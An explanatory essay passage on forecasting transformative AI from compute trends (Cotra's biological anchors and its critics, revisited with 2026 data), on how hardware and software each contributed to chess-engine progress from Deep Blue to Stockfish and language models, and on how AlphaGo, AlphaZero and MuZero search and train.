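In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she did this by asking how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much.

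Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, goes through the steps. A brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each carrying roughly one signal a second, and a signal is worth perhaps one FLOP. That makes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, within a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Cotra multiplied by ten because machines seemed less efficient than their natural counterparts. Japan already had a supercomputer that fast, but training a network takes vastly more compute than running it. She used six "anchors" to estimate how much more:

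| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain running from birth to adulthood | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
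| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since neurons appeared | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the weights of the short and long horizons the other way round, but the three horizons add up to 65% in both versions. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

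The lifetime figure multiplies 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second by 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 30 years. The evolution figure multiplies 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and by 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP a second for each animal, which in effect treats every animal as a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford such a training run. A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, so a run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. By 2040 each would have halved about eight times, reducing the cost roughly 65,000-fold to $150 billion. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years after that, reaching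 about $180 billion in 2040. On these round numbers, the 10<sup>33</sup> anchors become affordable in about 2040. Her median forecast for transformative AI was later, at 2052, partly because she treated each anchor as a wide range of possibilities and gave significant weight to the anchors that required more compute. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

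Yudkowsky thinks all forecasts of this type fail for the same reason. The date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph for the first but nothing comparable for the other two. He doesn't think the brain can substitute for the missing data, because a machine would use computation so differently. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concluded that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Similarly, Alexander imagines a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts space travel for the year when ships grow as large as the Moon.

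Cotra's model did account for better methods, by assuming that the compute required falls steadily. Yudkowsky replies that new methods don't simply reduce the compute that old ones need. If they did, he argues, researchers could have matched GPT-2 using only techniques from before 2017 and about twice the compute, or built a professional-level Go program with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds both absurd. This is his best argument, and it has some support from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that some improvements save more compute at larger scales.

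Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the estimate's purpose. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra described one expensive route to transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford that route, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Her date is therefore closer to a soft upper limit than to a prediction of how AI will be developed, and a surprising new method would only make AI arrive sooner.

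That works only if the expensive method would eventually produce AI. Yudkowsky doubted it would. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further tinkering. They therefore disagreed about whether a known method would produce AI on a big enough computer, and neither had a way to test this in 2021.

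They also disagree about what past failures show. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and notes that Cotra's report did the same. Karnofsky replies that the record fits the rule only loosely. He also defends Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI does arrive in the next few decades, Moravec will look impressive compared with everyone who dismissed the subject in 1988. Even so, Moravec's reasoning failed because he treated the compute needed to run a mind as enough to create one.

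### Whether complexity makes extra compute worthless

An argument from computational complexity leads to the opposite conclusion from all these forecasts. For many problems, the work grows very quickly with the size of the problem. If it doubles with every item added, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. On this view, even an enormous machine would be barely more capable than a modest one.

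Gwern Branwen quotes two versions of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The technologist Ramez Naam applies it to AI systems that design their successors. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*², then doubling the effort multiplies intelligence by only √2, or about 1.4. A machine of intelligence 2 would produce a successor only 70% as clever as itself, and progress would gradually stop. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, and he contrasts them with chess and Go.

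Gwern points out that the contrast fails because Go is also hard in the technical sense, yet programs play it far better than people. They can do so because complexity results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of intractability. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible. Naam's calculation is also flawed, because the machine could copy itself and get a successor 100% as clever.

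Gwern's other main reply is that a small advantage can matter a great deal. He compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.

These examples mostly come from competition, where being slightly better than a rival is enough. A codebreaker who almost factors a large number still can't read the message, so in that case complexity does protect the secret from bigger computers. Gwern replies that spies rarely attack the mathematics, because they can steal the key. The complexity argument is right that returns to compute diminish, in language models as elsewhere, but how much the gains are worth depends on the task and can't be inferred from its complexity class.

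### The forecasts in 2026

Carey was right that the 2018 trend could not last. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about 11-fold a year. If that growth had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the largest training runs would have passed 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP by early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the largest runs at somewhat more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

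Garfinkel's expectation of a disappointing plateau has proved less accurate. METR, a research organisation, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond that. The tasks are mostly in software, so the results are weaker evidence about other work. Garfinkel's forecast was also conditional on nothing major changing, and methods changed a good deal.

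Cotra's forecast also turned out to be too slow, because effective compute grew faster than she had assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in her model and in a later version by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The estimate for 2020 to 2025 is 10.7-fold a year, from a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a 3.0-fold improvement in methods. Over five years, the higher rate multiplies effective compute about 140,000-fold, rather than about 600-fold.

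Cotra had been close on spending and prices, and had more or less predicted the boom in data-centre building. Her error was mostly in algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 1.3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale this accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall:

$$\frac{\log(3.0/1.3)}{\log(10.7/3.6)}\approx 0.77$$

She had warned that this was the part she had researched least. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed a slower rate than that. So a forecast famous for relying on compute went wrong mainly by underestimating how fast methods would improve, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. However, the 3.0 figure is uncertain because it assumes equal savings at every scale, which is doubtful.

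Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-style networks looks poor, because models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond it, though with a great deal of added reinforcement learning. Alexander argues that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The biggest change he finds is the move in 2024 to models that use more compute at inference, which he considers too small to count. Others could reasonably count it, because it changed how much developers could get out of a given amount of training. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better. Alexander credits him with being largely right about this, which is a little early because transformative AI has not arrived.

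The largest training runs now use over a hundred times the lifetime anchor's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and no second Industrial Revolution has followed. The 10<sup>33</sup> anchors have not been reached, but their date can be re-estimated. After six years of methods improving threefold a year, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is worth about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2020 terms. If that 2020 equivalent grows 10.7-fold a year, it will reach 10<sup>33</sup> in four more years. That points to 2030, the same year that Crox gets by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches the current mood, but agreement with current opinion is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The date also assumes that spending will keep growing at its recent pace and that a system trained with that much compute would be transformative.

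## Hardware, software and the meaning of Deep Blue's victory at chess

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about how quickly methods would improve, which is hard to measure separately from improvements in hardware. Chess has better records of both than most fields, because people have tracked the strength of the programs and the speed of their machines since the 1950s. Chess also put the dispute about machine intelligence on the front pages in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier.

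### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue could not search a chess game to its end, so it used a shortened version of minimax. It looked some number of moves ahead, scored the positions there with a formula called an *evaluation function*, and worked backwards as if those scores were final results. *Alpha-beta search* avoided most of this computation.

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program looks no further. Scores are in pawns, so +0.5 means White has an advantage worth half a pawn.

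| White's move | Black's 1st reply | Black's 2nd reply | Black's 3rd reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | −1.0 | skipped | skipped | −1.0 at most |
| C | +0.8 | +0.1 | skipped | +0.1 at most |

Black will answer A with whatever is worst for White, so A is worth +0.2. The program turns to B, and the first reply it scores leaves White at −1.0. Black's other replies could only lower B's value, so the program drops B without scoring them. It drops C after two replies for the same reason. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still picks the move a full search would pick.

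The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had tried Black's +0.1 reply to C first, it could have dropped C one position earlier. With *b* moves available in every position and a search *d* moves deep, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> final positions, but with perfect ordering alpha-beta needs to score only

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

With 35 moves available in each position and a search depth of four, alpha-beta search examines only 2,449 positions instead of about 1.5 million if it always tries the best move first. A program that guesses well which moves are strong can therefore search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation, and guessing well takes some knowledge of chess.

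Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each controlling 16 custom chess chips. The nodes searched the first few moves in software and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and scored the positions they reached. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, report in "Deep Blue" (2002) that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That was enough to look roughly six moves ahead for each side on every line, and much further on lines full of checks and captures.

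### What "brute force" leaves out

Deep Blue combined human chess knowledge with the computing power that led people to call its victory brute force. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file, and the evaluation function added up a value for each one present. The designers set most of those values by hand.

The project initially focused on speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalls wanting to see the effect of making a machine like Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster. By the time of the rematch, he was trying to fit every evaluation term he could find in chess books onto a single chip. The team had redesigned the evaluation function, which covered about 6,400 patterns in 1996, after losing that year's match. Some of the additions addressed weaknesses exposed by Kasparov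 or found by the grandmaster Joel Benjamin in practice games. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so comparing the two matches can't show whether the knowledge or the hardware made the difference.

Whenever it could, Deep Blue took its opening moves from a book of about 4,000 positions prepared by Benjamin and other grandmasters, instead of calculating them. Once it left the book, statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games guided its play. For endings with five pieces or fewer, it looked up the result in a table. The book was important in the deciding game, in which Deep Blue played a knight sacrifice from it on the eighth move and Kasparov resigned after the nineteenth. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters, later said that the team had entered the sacrifice that morning.

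"Brute force" still fairly describes part of Deep Blue. The patterns it recognised were crude compared with a grandmaster's judgement, but deep search made up for much of what they missed.

### Dividing the credit over several decades

A single match is too little evidence to divide the credit between hardware and software, so researchers have looked at longer periods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used published rating lists, which showed that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She estimated that hardware accounted for about half of this progress, based on evidence of how much faster hardware alone improves play, though she calls that evidence "very noisy". Across all six fields she studied, which included Go and factoring large numbers, the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

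The Swedish rating list shows where the noise comes from. Between 2007 and 2012, all the progress at the top of the list came in one jump at the end of 2008. The organisers had just moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other lists also jumped then, although their hardware had not changed. Grace concludes that both the hardware and the software contributed. Researchers cannot make this check for much of the older data, because the hardware behind a rating is often unknown.

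Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware far more of the credit. They collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, along with the number of positions each could examine per second, and fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of speed. Each tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and the line accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The same method gave these figures in other fields:

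| Field | Variation that computing power accounts for | Gain with each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 49% | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts | 73–94% | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller |
| Protein folding | 87%, from five data points | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP only) | 85%, after removing the time trend | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

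Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% in chess to other causes, such as better algorithms. But it would be wrong to read the 88% as hardware's share, because speed and software improved together.

Suppose that hardware and software had each added exactly 20 rating points every year, while computer speeds rose tenfold every decade. A line fitted to ratings against speed would rise 400 points for each tenfold increase in speed, twice the true effect. Speed would also appear to explain 100% of the variation in ratings, even though software had produced half the gain.

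Besides the correlation, Thompson and colleagues point out that engineers in all five fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results. Those experiments establish that computing power helps, but not how much of the trend is due to it and how much to better algorithms. The unit of measurement makes the two harder to separate, because a more efficient program examines more positions per second on the same chip. In their conclusion, they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much weaker claim than the 88% suggests. Their finding that steady gains took exponential growth in computing power in all five fields is safer.

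### Running programs on machines from another era

Changing either hardware or software while holding the other fixed separates their effects more cleanly. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tried this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. He had it play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs, then used old speed tests to match each speed to a machine. Stockfish 8 still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second. The 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million. With better software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that the software gains were equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than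 ten years of hardware progress.

Hippke estimates the error in his compute figures at perhaps 20%, which hardly matters beside a hundredfold difference. He kept memory constant even though a 1994 computer would have had much less, but he later found that memory makes only a small difference. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Stockfish's developers test their changes over enormous numbers of games on volunteers' computers. Nobody in 1994 could have run that many games, so some of what Hippke counts as software is the product of later hardware.

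Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, raised this problem and a related one. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the three. The experiment needed to run an old program on new hardware, the reverse of Hippke's test.

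For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium. On modern hardware, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and won none. That result puts its rating at about 2,689, a gain of 274 points from roughly 200 times the compute. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a 2020 computer was 1,215 points, so Hippke attributes 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to software.

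But this split depends on upgrading the hardware first. His two tests together allow a rough estimate of what happens in the other order. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 on the 486, so Stockfish 13 might reach about 2,900 on the slightly faster Pentium:

| | 1994 Pentium | 2020 computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 2,900 (estimate) | 3,630 | about 730 |
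| **Gain from software** | about 485 | 941 | |

Upgrading the software first adds about 485 points and leaves about 730 for the hardware, so hardware accounts for 60% of the total instead of 23%. The figures are approximate because the ratings come from different lists, but the difference is too large for that to explain. It arises because the newer program gains far more from a fast computer than Rebel does, which is Christiano's third kind of progress. Neither order is correct, since hardware and software advanced together.

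Compute's share of the gain also depends on the period. Hippke attributes 30 to 50% of the gain between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021 to compute, depending on the rating list. Over 25 years he gets about 22%, because a fixed program gains less from each further increase in speed. Rebel's 274-point gain equals about 119 points for each tenfold increase, half the slope that Thompson and colleagues found across different programs. Their line stays straight partly because programmers kept replacing programs that had stopped gaining much from faster machines.

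### What people had expected of chess

Deep Blue's victory matters outside computer science mainly because people took chess as a test of thought. Shannon wrote in 1950 that skilful chess was generally thought to require thinking, so a machine that played it well would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

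Before computers played chess well, it was reasonable to guess that doing so required general intelligence. The only good players were people, who seemed to rely on memory, planning and imagination, which they also use in everything else they do. No machine could yet search billions of positions. People continued to associate chess with general intelligence, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives this as one reason the 1997 match seemed so significant.

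The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected to such inferences since the 1960s. People often remember him for belittling the chess programs of 1965 and then losing to a better one, MacHack, in 1967. His more serious argument, which he credits to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), is that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting eventual success, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Dreyfus also thought that strong human players see at once which few moves deserve attention, and that a program that examines millions of moves is therefore not on the way to playing as people do.

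He was largely right about Deep Blue, whose chips and 8,000 patterns were useful only for chess. His argument, though, applies equally to every early success, including those that led to further progress. It shows that a chess victory doesn't guarantee such progress, but finding out whether a method can be extended requires examining the method itself. Alpha-beta search with a hand-built evaluation function could not be extended, but the broader idea of combining search with an evaluation of positions reappeared in AlphaGo.

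In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a machine could play chess at that level without deep thought, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

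John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was disappointed for a different reason. In "AI as Sport", a review published in *Science* a few weeks after the match, he recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies. He also saw the machine's need for many millions of times as much computing as a human player as a sign of how little anyone understood about intelligence.

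Hippke's experiment weakens the complaint about quantity, because 70 million instructions a second is far below Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> for the brain. It does less to weaken the complaint about science, because Stockfish became so efficient through many successive improvements specific to chess, which is about what one would expect from breeding racing flies.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

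People who say that critics redefine intelligence every time a machine succeeds often cite Hofstadter's change of mind. Hofstadter had already quoted a version of this complaint, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," in the same 1979 book, where he called it Tesler's theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

The usual reply is that Deep Blue disproved an assumption about chess without changing the meaning of intelligence. The assumption was that any machine able to play chess at champion level must have general intelligence. Deep Blue played at that level, but it couldn't play draughts, let alone discuss poetry, and hardly anyone on either side claimed it had general intelligence. The assumption therefore had to be abandoned. Shannon left out this option, in which a person keeps the same concept of thinking and concludes that chess doesn't need it.

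Whether a critic can use this reply depends on what they said before the match. Hofstadter can, because his 1979 prediction already described general intelligence as something that would extend to poetry and moods. Deep Blue failed that standard in 1997 and would have failed it in 1979. He gave up only a belief about which tasks require general intelligence. A critic who had said that champion chess was intelligence, and then denied it after the match, would have changed the standard once a machine had met it. The same criticism applies to anyone who never names an achievement that would change their mind.

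A critic who revises a claim, even honestly, should become somewhat less confident. Hofstadter had been sure that chess needed general intelligence, and he was wrong, so there was reason to doubt the next claim that a task required it. Enthusiasts should be cautious too, because if people are bad at judging which tasks require general intelligence, a machine's success at a task thought to require it is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks, at least until someone has examined how the machine did it.

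### Language models at the chessboard

Unlike Deep Blue, language models can do many kinds of tasks, and researchers have recently begun to measure how well these models play chess without help from a chess program.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, opened the Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening knockout tournament among eight models. For the main ranking, according to Chessdom, each pair played more than 40 matches using text alone, with no tools and no software to check their moves. Just making legal moves was a serious obstacle. In the knockout, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games to o3 because it failed to do so.

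By February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant improvement over the previous Gemini generation, but Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings* quotes Hassabis as acknowledging that all the models still played at a weak amateur level. Companies have released stronger general models since, so his description may be out of date.

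In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 language models over more than 800 games and found similar weaknesses. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. For comparison, Stockfish 14 was rated 3,745 in 2021. Under the Elo formula, it would be expected to lose about one point in four million games against an opponent rated 1,100, though the two ratings come from different pools and nobody has tested the formula over such a gap.

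Google also says that the Gemini models' written reasoning shows strategic thinking in terms of familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. That is weak evidence of how they choose their moves, because a model can learn the vocabulary from chess books. Queen, a system that researchers at Princeton released in October 2026, shows that a language model can discuss chess without being able to play it well. In Queen, a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero assesses the position, and a small language model turns the assessment into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the network alone has a rating of 2,987 and the combined system 2,697. Without the network, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Larger language models play better than that, but nearly all of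 Queen's skill comes from the chess network.

Lack of compute doesn't explain why language models play chess poorly. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 10,000 tokens before it moves. At about two FLOP per weight, one move takes 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. Stockfish 8 on the 486 would run about 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> instructions in three minutes and play at Kasparov's level. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the language model does over 100,000 times as much calculation and plays far worse. For a fixed task, a suitable method can matter more than an enormous amount of compute.

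Language models' weak chess shows that breadth doesn't guarantee skill at any particular task. It doesn't show that they lack general intelligence, since most people play weak chess too. Their illegal moves are stronger evidence of such a lack, because the models were probably trained on far more writing about chess than any grandmaster has read, while a child who has learned the rules can usually follow them. The ban on tools also matters, because a language model that can run programs could use Stockfish. The combination would have both breadth and superhuman skill at chess, even though the model itself would be no better at the game.

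## How AlphaGo and its successors worked, and what computing power contributed

The search methods that made Stockfish efficient at chess never produced a strong Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but for most of the two decades after Deep Blue, the best Go programs played no better than strong amateurs.

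Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, attribute Go's difficulty for computers to its enormous search space and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves. To look four moves ahead, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search must score 124,999 positions, about 50 times as many as in chess. This gap grows as the search looks further ahead, but faster computers could have made up part of it.

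Scoring positions was the harder problem. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Go all stones are alike. A stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a fight on the other side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked. Alpha-beta search also works badly with unreliable scores, because it passes the most extreme score up the tree, and that score is often the most inaccurate.

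### Monte Carlo tree search and the first AlphaGo

In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which avoids having to score an unfinished position. From a given position, the program plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves. Such a game is called a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that a player wins is a rough estimate of that player's chances. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

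1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that have done well so far or that it has hardly tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It adds that position to its tree.
3. It estimates who is winning there.
4. It goes back along the path and updates the average result of every move on it.

When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Because the search averages many estimates, their errors tend to cancel out. Go programs built this way reached strong amateur level, but they relied on hand-made rules for choosing moves, both in the tree and in the rollouts.

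AlphaGo replaced most of those rules with neural networks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the early versions in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It trained the value network to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a game, the program used the policy network to limit its search to promising moves, and scored positions using both the value network and rollouts. This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, running on 176 GPUs.

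The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. AlphaGo Zero relied much more on this kind of self-play.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and described a long-standing ambition to do without human knowledge, which can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games or use rollouts. A single network took the current board position and the last few before it as input, and produced a probability for every move and a *value* between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

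The search chose which move to follow by giving each one a score:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has found after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, and *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has followed it. The sum adds these counts over all moves, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely examined.

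Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, spread over three moves:

| Move | Visits | Average value *Q* | Network's probability *P* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 36 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C | 4 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

C has the worst average, but four visits are too few to rule it out, so its bonus is large enough to give it the highest score. The search follows C to a new position, which the network values at −0.60. C's average falls to −0.20 and its bonus shrinks, so its score drops below 0.14 and the next visit goes to A. If the network had valued the new position highly, C's average would have risen and the search would have kept returning to it.

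AlphaGo Zero used this search to play against itself, and every position it met became a training example. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, *v* is the value the network had predicted, π(*a*) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for it. If the network had predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search gave 70% of its visits to a move that the network had rated at 50%, training raises the network's probability for that move. The last term, whose constant *c* is separate from the one in the search, keeps the weights small.

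The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to pick, without searching, the moves that the search took 1,600 visits to find, and the next search starts from that improved network. The network also trains on the result of each game, which the rules determine independently of its judgments, so its misjudgments can be corrected.

DeepMind started AlphaGo Zero's network with random weights. After three hours of training it played like a human beginner, focused on capturing stones, and after 70 hours its games involved several battles at once. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

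### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

AlphaGo Zero still contained a few tricks that suited only Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight versions and randomly rotated or reflected positions during the search. This would be wrong in chess, because pawns move in only one direction.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made AlphaZero by dropping AlphaGo Zero's use of board symmetries, no longer tuning the search separately for each game, and allowing for draws. AlphaZero also continually updated a single network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had generated its games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55% of a 400-game test.

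AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on the number of legal moves. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

AlphaZero also had to be given the exact rules, because its search used them to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser, Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues described in "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" (2020), learned a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a proposed move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third part takes any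 such list and estimates which moves are good and what the outcome is likely to be.

MuZero's search runs entirely on these lists, which need not resemble a board. Training compares the predictions with the moves the search chose and what later happened, over several moves in a row. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games, whose rules DeepMind had not programmed into it. In the board games, the surrounding software still supplied some information about the rules by listing the legal moves in the actual position and reporting the winner.

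### The few chips that played and the many that trained

The results of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero come from matches in which each ran on a single machine with four TPUs:

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
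| AlphaZero (Go) | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–40 |
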